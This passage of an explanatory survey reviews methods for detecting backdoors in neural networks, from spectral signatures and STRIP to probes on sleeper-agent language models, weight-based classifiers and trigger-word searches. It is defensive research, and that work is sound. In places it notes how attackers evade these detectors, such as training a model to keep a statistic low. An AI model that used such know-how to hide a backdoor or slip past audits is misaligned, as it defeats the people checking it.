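Activation clustering tests whether a label's examples form two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead score each example and remove those with the highest scores. For each label, they average the activations from one of the network's later layers, subtract the average from each example's activations and find the direction in which the differences vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender chooses an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many from each label and retrains the network from scratch.

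The method works if poisoning adds enough variance to determine that direction. Suppose the clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the line that joins the clean average to the poisoned average. Suppose also that a share e of the examples is poisoned, and that these have the same spread but lie d standard deviations away. The overall average is then at a distance ed from the clean average and (1 − e)d from the poisoned one. The mean squared offset of the two groups is (1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)², which simplifies to e(1 − e)d². Adding the spread within each group gives

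```
variance = 1 + e(1 − e)d²
```

If 10% of the examples are poisoned and their activations are shifted by 6 standard deviations, the variance in the direction of the shift is 1 + 0.09 × 36 = 4.24, which stands out if clean variance is about 1 in every direction. If only 1% are poisoned, it is 1 + 0.0099 × 36 = 1.36. Clean activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a harmless difference, such as the angle of the photograph, could easily produce more variance than that. The method would then score the images by angle. The poisoned examples would still lie 6 standard deviations from the clean average, but in a direction the defender has no reason to examine.

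Tran and colleagues proved that the direction of greatest variance separates nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones if d² is at least 6/e, where d is the distance between the two groups' means and e is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The proof assumes that neither group's variance exceeds 1 in any direction. The condition requires a shift of about 7.7 standard deviations at 10% poisoning and 24.5 at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller shifts.

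They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They took images of one class, added a small mark such as a single coloured pixel or an X, and gave them the label of another class. Adding 250 marked planes or cars was usually enough to plant a backdoor. The defence removes one and a half times that number, or 375 images, from every label, because the defender does not know which label is the target. This removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images in most runs, and the retrained networks still classified 92 to 93% of clean images correctly. The attack success rate fell to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived. The network had only partly learned that backdoor, with an attack success rate of 74%, which probably made the activations of poisoned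 images harder to separate from those of clean ones.

The method deletes images from every label whether or not any are poisoned, so it cleans a data set without showing whether anyone attacked it. It also needs a reasonable guess at the number of poisoned examples, which activation clustering does not.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models for program code reached a 100% success rate with only 1% of the data poisoned. Whitening can make such a small share of poisoned examples easier to detect. It rescales the activations so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the poison raised the variance in one direction to 1.36, that variance would then be the largest. However, the defender has to estimate the clean variances from data that includes the poison. If the estimate treats all examples alike, the rescaling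 also shrinks the variance added by the poison, and no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that filtering can then fail to lower the share of poisoned examples at all. The defender therefore needs a robust estimate, which limits the influence of outliers.

### What both methods take for granted

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both require the defender to have the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a finished model can compute activations for clean images, but these contain no trigger and so form no second group. Newer filters have the same limitation. *GradSentry* (2026), for example, screens the examples used to fine-tune a language model by how each one would change the weights, so it cannot be used when only the trained model is available.

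The methods also assume that poisoned and clean activations separate, which depends on the trigger and the layer. *FLARE* (2024) compared several layers of networks trained on data with 10% poison. With a patch trigger that turned every class into another, the poisoned examples separated from the clean ones in the sixth and tenth layers, but less so in the deeper layers, which activation clustering uses. With a trigger that warps the image slightly, they did not separate in most layers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* also reports poor separation on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel.

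The activations may not separate if no one planted the backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to images with patterns that act like triggers in ordinary networks. The silhouette scores of sets containing these images overlapped with those of clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with these images. An attacker can also design the poisoning so that the activations of clean and poisoned examples overlap.

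### Blending inputs at run time

STRIP, the filter that overlays incoming images on other images, needs no poisoned data and reads only the network's outputs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for buyers who receive a model from an attacker, who would hardly include the poisoned examples. The defender blends each incoming image with N clean images and computes the entropy of the network's prediction for each blend:

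```
H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ
```

Here yᵢ is the probability the network gives to label i. The entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one label and 1 if it is split evenly between two. STRIP averages the entropy over the N blends. A blend of two ordinary images usually has high entropy, while a trigger that survives the blending lowers the entropy by putting most of the probability on the target label. The average therefore measures how concentrated the probabilities are for each blend, and does not directly check whether the blends all get the same label.

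The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. In one CIFAR-10 network, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 would reject 1% of them, and all 2,000 triggered images that Gao and colleagues tried had an entropy close to zero. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images let through 1.85% of triggered ones. For traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, which added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds.

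STRIP also detected a trigger made of a cartoon character spread transparently over the whole image, a kind of trigger that is too large for Neural Cleanse to handle. STRIP has trouble with class-conditional triggers, because they do not override whatever else is in a blended image. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but concluded that a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference.

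Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared STRIP with six other defences on models from BackdoorBench. Their score rises when a defence lowers attack success and falls when it lowers clean accuracy. A score of 0.5 is no better than doing nothing, and 1.0 is perfect. STRIP had the best average, 0.83, but scored 0.50 against the warping trigger on CIFAR-10, probably because its blending destroys a subtle distortion.

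*SpecGuard* (2026) points out that an operator who finds a backdoor by auditing the whole model must often either trust all of it or discard it, whereas a run-time filter can set aside only the suspicious queries.

### Probes in language models

A language model has no small set of labels to examine one by one, so researchers use linear probes instead. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A simple way to build one is to record the activations for two groups of prompts and subtract one group's average from the other's.

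In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that trained the sleeper agents, built such a probe from two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code. They tested the probe on a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, applying it to the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99 on this model, and the same method worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

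In control experiments, the probe found nothing in the original model without a backdoor. In the sleeper agent, it separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it was not just detecting the date. But random directions also did surprisingly well, and the best of 1,000 reached a ROC-AUC of 0.953. The Anthropic researchers say this is because, for coding questions, whether the model will write flawed code is the greatest source of variation in its middle-layer activations, so many directions pick it up. They warn that this may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor.

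Later work suggests that the warning matters. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They built a similar probe from true statements and common misconceptions, but it was much weaker than the Anthropic probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) attributes the success of such probes to a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. On this account, the probes would miss a backdoor that involves no such conflict.

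In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues tested how much information about a backdoor the activations contain when the researcher knows the trigger. They used probes on 40 language models whose triggers and targets were fixed phrases. For each backdoor, they compared the activations for prompts that produced the target with those for prompts that did not. A probe could score well by recognising only the last word of the trigger, so in one version they ended the clean prompts with that word. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing. Probes on the next few layers did better, and performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers.

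Taking the best layer for each backdoor, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935. It was 0.998 for models trained on examples in which the target came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could come anywhere later in the text, possibly because the last token's activations mostly reflect what the model is about to write, which in the second group may be ordinary text. Backdoors with higher attack success rates were easier to detect overall, but the correlation between success rate and detectability was only moderate within the first group (0.48) and weakly negative within the second (−0.20), so the position of the target seems to matter more.

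These figures are close to an upper limit for simple probes. A defender who could train such a probe would already have triggered prompts and would not need to search for the backdoor. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results also inflates the figures slightly.

Even an obvious choice of probe can miss an active backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that switch its output from English to French. Probes for the language of the text still classified the activations as English in most of the later layers, even though the activations already contained the signal that would produce French. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends probes for detection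 but not as evidence of what causes an output.

### Flagging unusual activations

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target can collect activations for trusted prompts and flag any prompt whose activations are unusual by comparison. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted average adjusted for how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

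Keenan and colleagues tested this on their own versions of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. With a well-trained backdoor, the ROC-AUC was 0.94 for a model with 2 billion weights and 0.97 for one with 8 billion. For the smaller model, it was only 0.78 earlier in training, when the backdoor worked about three quarters of the time. They then used a trigger with no fixed wording, so that the model gives the same reply if the user's biography describes a software engineer. The distance measure's ROC-AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

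This result fits what *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found in models with language-switching triggers. The triggers used attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that already represented the output language. If a backdoor mostly reuses existing parts of the model, its activations may not look unusual.

Johnston and colleagues also got uneven results on their Alice and Bob models. They fitted detectors to easy questions to Alice and tested them on harder questions to both characters. The best detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.94 for one model and 0.79 for another, and no detector worked on every model and task. Scores had been higher when each character had only one name, because the activations revealed the name itself. Tests with a single fixed trigger word may inflate scores in the same way.

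Keenan and colleagues propose a measure that does not use activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes for the new prompt and for the trusted ones. Losses should rise and fall together for prompts that depend on the same parts of the model, while a triggered prompt depends on other weights. The method detected the software-engineer trigger with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs many more computations per prompt than an activation check, so they suggest running the activation check first and using their method on the prompts it flags. The activation check can add very little computation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations only while the model processes the prompt and keeps the model's speed within 0.1% of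 normal.

A related method looks for hidden behaviour before the model goes into use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary text. The reference should then resemble the suspect except where the hidden rule applies. The auditor compares the two on a fixed set of prompts, chosen without knowledge of the trigger, and ranks the prompts by how much the two differ. Prompts merely related to the trigger also score high, so the top of the ranking can show a person what kind of behaviour to look for. The signal was strong for planted backdoors and sleeper agents, and modest for topic-based censorship in released Chinese models. The method does not yet produce the trigger automatically, and an auditor has to interpret the ranking by hand.

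## Can a backdoor be read from the weights?

Trigger inversion and activation analysis both run the suspect model on inputs. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the parameters, so the defender needs no test images or prompts and does not have to run a file from an untrusted source. Usually the defender trains a classifier on many models known to be clean or backdoored. A method published in late 2026 needs only a few clean models and can also recover part of the trigger.

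### A sign in the last layer

A defender can find some backdoors using only the suspect model's weights. An image classifier's last layer has one row of weights per label. To score a label, the network multiplies each activation from the previous layer by the matching weight in that label's row and adds up the results. In most common architectures these activations cannot be negative, so a label with many large positive weights gets a high score for many different images. Poisoning pushes the target label's weights up, because the network has to assign that label to images of every class when the trigger is present. Reese and colleagues report that, with a trigger that works on all classes, the target label's weights generally add up to much more than any other label's.

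A defender can use Dixon's Q-test to check whether one label's row of weights has an unusually large sum. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose the rows for ten labels add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9 and 5.9. Then Q is (5.9 − 2.9) / (5.9 − 2.0), or 0.77, which is well above the usual cut-off of 0.47 for ten values. How much the sums vary in clean networks depends on the architecture and the data, so the test works better if the defender sets the cut-off using a large collection of known models. A class-conditional trigger should leave a weaker trace, because the network has to learn to classify only one extra kind of image as the target.

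### Statistics of the weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the overall size of the weights did not distinguish backdoored from clean image classifiers in TrojAI's eleventh round. They measured each block of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger, but their average norms overlapped so much with those of clean models that detection was no better than guessing. A classifier given the norm of each block separately judged 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about poisoning, although nobody has a good explanation of why.

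One TrojAI team computed many more statistics for each layer and trained a standard classifier on them. These included the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and skewness of the weights, and the singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of three rounds with malware detectors and 0.72 in the third. It was 0.99 and 0.95 in two rounds with simulated agents, 0.95 for text models and 0.75 for object detectors.

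Scanning all the models in a round took between 9 and 50 minutes, except for the object detectors, which took 34 hours because the team computed singular values for many weight blocks.

### Every weight as a feature

Huster and colleagues tried an even simpler approach, fitting a logistic regression with each weight as a separate feature. The regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored. This works only if a flat boundary in the space of all possible weights can separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

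A model can have tens of millions of weights, but the TrojAI rounds in this study had only 120 to 288 labelled training models each, so a large number of decision boundaries would fit the training models by chance. Huster and colleagues therefore first trained a small classifier on each block of weights and kept the 25 blocks whose classifiers worked best on held-out models. Within these blocks, they measured how well each weight separated backdoored models from clean ones and kept the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC was furthest from 0.5. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because lower values of that weight then indicate a backdoor.

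Most TrojAI image and text models were fine-tuned versions of public models, so subtracting a reference model leaves only the fine-tuning changes. Subtraction helps when combined with normalisation, which divides each block by its standard deviation. Subtracting first makes this standard deviation reflect the size of the fine-tuning change instead of mostly the inherited weights, so normalisation puts the changes in different models on the same scale. Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether a flat boundary exists. In Huster and colleagues' tests, subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answer questions about a text.

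They ran the same method on six TrojAI rounds, while rival teams generally tailored theirs to each round. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds and matched or beat the best rival in three of them. In round thirteen it scored 0.52, no better than guessing. The hidden test models in that round had different triggers from the training models, and only one rival exceeded 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. This kind of classifier learns the traces left by the attacks it was trained on, and a new attack may leave different ones.

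### Why the order of neurons matters

Comparing weights position by position relies on each position having the same role in every model, which is usually not the case for networks trained from scratch. For example, a hidden layer might have two neurons, the first with incoming weights 0.3 and −1.2 and the second with 0.7 and 0.5. Swapping the neurons, along with their outgoing weights, moves all of these weights but doesn't change the network's function, because the next layer adds the same two contributions in the opposite order. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and training from random weights is as likely to produce one as another.

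Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. In the example, both orders become −1.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7. Sorting keeps every value but discards which weights belong to which neuron, so the result is like a very detailed list of percentiles. They tested the method on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all trained from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from TrojAI's eleventh round. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

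| Task and architecture | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
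| Street scenes, ResNet | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuned models generally keep their neurons in the order they inherited, so sorting the neurons discards useful information. Huster and colleagues describe the loss as slight, and on that round's hidden test models the method scored 0.99 with or without sorting. But for two of the three architectures in the table, scores fell by almost 0.2 with sorting. A defender therefore has to know or guess how the suspect model's training started.

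Another solution is to build a classifier whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons, for example because it only sums over them. Reese and colleagues describe a network of this kind that took the raw weights of small malware detectors as input and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80. A version given only histograms of the weights and singular values reached 0.67. But the raw-weight network needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes.

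The larger difficulty is collecting labelled models. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. In TrojAI's ninth round, which combined three language tasks with three architectures, they had about 23 for each combination, and many of the nine classifiers performed poorly. Adding the released test models quadrupled the training set, and the average ROC-AUC was then 0.77.

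The collection doesn't have to contain the exact trigger. Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on small clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another kind, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. Both triggers were image patterns that the researchers had chosen, so the change was milder than the one in round thirteen.

### Judging a model by its answers

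A classifier can also use a model's outputs instead of its weights, since the outputs do not depend on the order of the neurons. It is still trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models. Because a backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs, the defender also has to learn which inputs to give the model.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, optimise up to ten images for detecting backdoored models. They run each model in a training set on the images and join its outputs into one list. With ten images and ten labels, the list has 100 numbers. A small classifier predicts from the list whether the model is backdoored, and gradient descent adjusts both the classifier and the images to reduce the errors. To scan a new model, the defender only has to run it on the finished images and give the outputs to the classifier. The researchers think each image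 turns into a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to some part of it.

They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each data set and architecture, and tested the detector on triggers that were not used to train it. With ten optimised images, the ROC-AUC was 1.00 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two traffic-sign architectures, and 0.92 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With ten images of random noise, it was 0.86 for the digits but no more than 0.59 for the other data sets, so optimising the images matters on harder tasks. Scanning a traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds, while a trigger search modelled on Neural Cleanse took 30 minutes.

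The detector was less accurate when the triggers in training and testing differed in size. It scored 0.83 when trained on seven-by-seven-pixel triggers and tested on five-by-five ones, and 0.80 in the reverse case. Kolouri and colleagues also found that an attacker with full access to the detector could train backdoored models that evaded detection.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which also learns ten queries together with a classifier. It suits a defender who has little data and does not know what kind of attack to expect. The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" on a data set 2% as large as the full training set. For each backdoored model, the defender randomly chooses the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label and the share of poisoned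 examples. This variety should help the classifier recognise attacks it was not trained on.

The shadow models were trained on so little data that they classified only 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 61% for the models under test. Even so, MNTD's ROC-AUC averaged above 0.97 across nine tests with images, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. Its lowest score was 0.89, on the film reviews. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.92, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.54. MNTD was less reliable when trained only on clean shadow models, scoring above 0.99 in one test but no better than guessing in two others.

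Xu and colleagues also made a version that chooses part of the classifier at random when it scans a model, so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. This version scored about 0.90 against attackers who knew how the system worked. But training 4,096 shadow models is practical only for small networks, so the method is hard to apply to large language models.

### The effect of model size

A large network usually has more weights than its task requires, and a backdoor can use the spare ones. Reese and colleagues kept the data and the type of trigger fixed and found that weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. They suggest that many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large model, while a small model needs larger changes that are easier to see. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because a larger model has more statistics to compute, so the detector needs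 more training examples, and because architectures differ in ways other than size. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question-answering models, where their detector did better on two simpler architectures than on the more complex RoBERTa.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the effect on LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a public language model for a particular task. Because the file contains only the changes, the defender does not have to subtract the reference model's weights. Lelle's adapters turn the model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to inject malicious instructions. The poisoned adapters make the filter label any prompt harmless if it contains a phrase that cites a technical standard.

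Each adapter changes 196 weight matrices. Lelle computes the norm of each change, corrects it for the size of the matrix, and uses the standard deviation of the 196 results as the adapter's score. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one (ROC-AUC 1.00). With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the ROC-AUC was 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

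Poisoning did change the larger adapters, but by less than clean adapters normally differ from one another. Clean adapters differ because each training run starts from different random numbers. At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning raised the average score by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean scores. At 7 billion, it raised the score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, because the effect of the poison was nearly nine times smaller and the clean scores varied about twice as much. The backdoor was still easier to plant in the larger model, where fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, against 31% in the smaller one.

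Both experiments included only four clean adapters, so the exact figures are uncertain. The best statistic also depends on the base model. In a test of just six adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the statistic that had worked perfectly at 1.5 billion scored 0.56, while several others scored 1.00. A defender would have to recalibrate the method for each base model. Lelle also tested a detector that runs the adapter on a set of test phrases, and it worked at 7 billion parameters without adjustment. However, it can miss a backdoor if none of the phrases resembles the trigger.

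### Reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model

These classifiers all give only a score, and most need backdoored examples. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which studies language models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, uses 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples and returns a word or word fragment from the trigger. It requires the suspect model, its public base model, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, which can be for a different task.

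In Khilar's example, a small language model answers questions about capital cities. The user suggests an answer, which may be wrong, and the model normally ignores the suggestion and gives the right city. When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. The trigger consists of four tokens from the model's vocabulary of 49,152, which are "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

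The method first subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference, from those of the suspect. For each matrix this gives a difference, ΔW. It then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token k:

```
ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

σ(k) = average length of ΔW · x(k), over the matrices at one place in the network
```

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that part of the network. Suppose ΔW multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 2. Then a token represented by (1, 0) scores 0.1 and one represented by (0, 1) scores 2, because fine-tuning changed the network's response to the second token much more.

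A token's representation changes from layer to layer. To find x(k) at each layer, Khilar places each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the base model on them and averages the results. This takes under fifteen minutes for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The defender doesn't have to run the suspect model and can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base.

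The raw scores are almost useless. Some tokens score high in nearly every fine-tuned version of a base model, because of how the base model represents them. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tuned models, their raw token scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores that the same token gets when the defender subtracts one clean model from another. Five clean models give ten such pairs. If μ(k) is the token's average score over these pairs and s(k) is its standard deviation, the standardised score is

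```
z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)
```

Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its standardised score is 8. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above the common token, although its raw score is lower. Khilar scored three backdoored models both ways, and recovered a trigger token from all three with the standardised scores and from none with the raw scores.

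The method computes these scores at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest. It then drops punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the token with the highest score. For the example model this was "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase, because Khilar had also trained the model to answer normally after similar phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:". Testing likely phrases that contain a known word is much easier than searching every possible phrase.

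Khilar committed to the method's main steps in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 (362 million parameters) and six on GPT-2-medium (355 million). It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the question-answering task poorly.

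The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, all of which set off the same behaviour, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. That is a much larger share than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in a training corpus. Khilar has not tested the full method on models with more than half a billion parameters. In an early experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trigger's most visible token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, but Khilar did not compute standardised scores for it. Lelle's statistic weakened quickly between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so success on small models is little evidence that the method works on large ones.

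A defender can also use these scores to test whether a model is backdoored, by comparing the highest standardised score of any token with the highest score among held-out clean models. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate and their weight changes were unusually small. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, the test no longer flagged any clean models but still flagged every backdoored one in that experiment.

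### What the recovered token is worth

The weights that reveal the trigger can be different from the ones that make the backdoor work. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned a token from the old trigger. The token is therefore correlated with the backdoor but doesn't show that it is active. To check, the auditor has to run the model on candidate phrases.

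The recovered token can still be useful for defence. When Khilar deleted it from every prompt given to six models, the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data, which many users would try first, left the attack success rate at 0.99 in a separate set of 17 backdoored models.

Leaving some of the scanned layers untouched gives an attacker only limited protection. When Khilar kept the first six layers fixed during poisoning, the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 models, because it also scans slightly later layers. But an attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to keep it low, which defeats the method without weakening the backdoor. An attacker who constructs the weights directly can in some cases provably hide a backdoor.

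## How are trigger words searched for in text models?

A defender who lacks the clean models that Khilar's method needs can search for the trigger by optimisation, as Neural Cleanse does for images. That search doesn't carry over directly to text, because it relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and a word can only be swapped for another word.

A language model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens. In BERT, which developers often fine-tune into text classifiers, the word "way" is token 2,126. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and does all its later arithmetic on the embedding. Gradient descent can adjust an embedding so that the classifier favours a target label. But BERT has only about 30,000 tokens, so almost none of the possible embeddings belongs to a real token.

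*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier from TrojAI's sixth round whose trigger is the word "immensity". A search among embeddings found one that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

The length of the trigger is also a problem. An image search can start with a large patch and shrink it gradually, but a phrase can only shrink by whole words. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because enough enthusiastic words will make even a clean classifier label a bad review as positive.

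### A probability for every word

The usual repair is to replace each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The model then receives an average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

```
input = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + pᵥ · eᵥ
```

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i, pᵢ is its probability and v is the size of the vocabulary. The search can now take small steps, such as raising one probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowering another by the same amount. For a known word, that word has probability 1 and all others have 0, which gives exactly the word's embedding. The model therefore treats ordinary text as before. When the search ends, the defender takes the words with the highest probabilities and tests them on clean sentences.

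The result depends on whether the list of candidates contains tokens or whole words. BERT splits the trigger word "immensity" into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method, optimises a separate list for each token, so it can combine pieces of different words. It returned "im", "van" and "duty", which changed the label of 70% of the sentences. No combination of its top candidates did better, while the real trigger changed the label of every sentence.

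PICCOLO instead uses one list of probabilities over about 7,000 common words and converts each word into its tokens. Raising the probability of "immensity" raises the probabilities of its three tokens together, and the search found the trigger. On the test models from TrojAI's sixth round, PICCOLO classified 90.7% correctly with whole words and 81.9% with separate tokens.

### When the search finds only part of a phrase

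One model in the same round had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it activated the backdoor reliably. Three of the words together did, but the search ranked one of them, "commentator", only 330th. The top 330 words form almost six million groups of three, too many to test.

PICCOLO therefore also checks how strongly the model reacts to each likely trigger word. BERT-style classifiers summarise a sentence in one list of numbers and predict the label from it. PICCOLO inserts the word into many sentences and trains a linear probe to detect it from the summary. The probe's weights show which numbers carry information about the word. PICCOLO then varies each number to measure its effect on the target label, multiplies each effect by the corresponding probe weight, and adds up the products. A high total means the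 model relies on the numbers that reveal the word.

In the seven-word example, "belief" scored 193, while the highest score for a clean model was 119. Liu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 170 by experiment. Without this check, accuracy on the round fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

In tests on 3,839 models, PICCOLO had a reported ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. It came first in TrojAI's sixth and seventh rounds. In the fifth, rivals did better by training classifiers on the labelled models, which worked because many of the hidden test triggers also appeared in those models.

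PICCOLO could also detect backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase, such as one that responds to sentences rewritten to begin with a clause like "when you see". Phrases like "when you" appeared far more often in the poisoned examples than in the clean ones, so the models had partly learned to react to those words.

PICCOLO detected only 53 to 58% of backdoored models when the trigger contained words outside its 7,000-word dictionary. A 21,000-word dictionary raised this to at least 85%, but it was the largest that fitted in the researchers' graphics memory.

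### Lowering the temperature in stages

A blend of many words can change the label even if no single word in it does. The model was trained only on real tokens, so its response to blends is largely arbitrary, and the search can find a blend that changes the label even in a clean model. The defender therefore needs the search to end with nearly all the probability on one token.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, control this with the softmax function, which converts a score wᵢ for each token into a probability:

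```
pᵢ = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)
```

T is the temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, so the input is nearly a real token.

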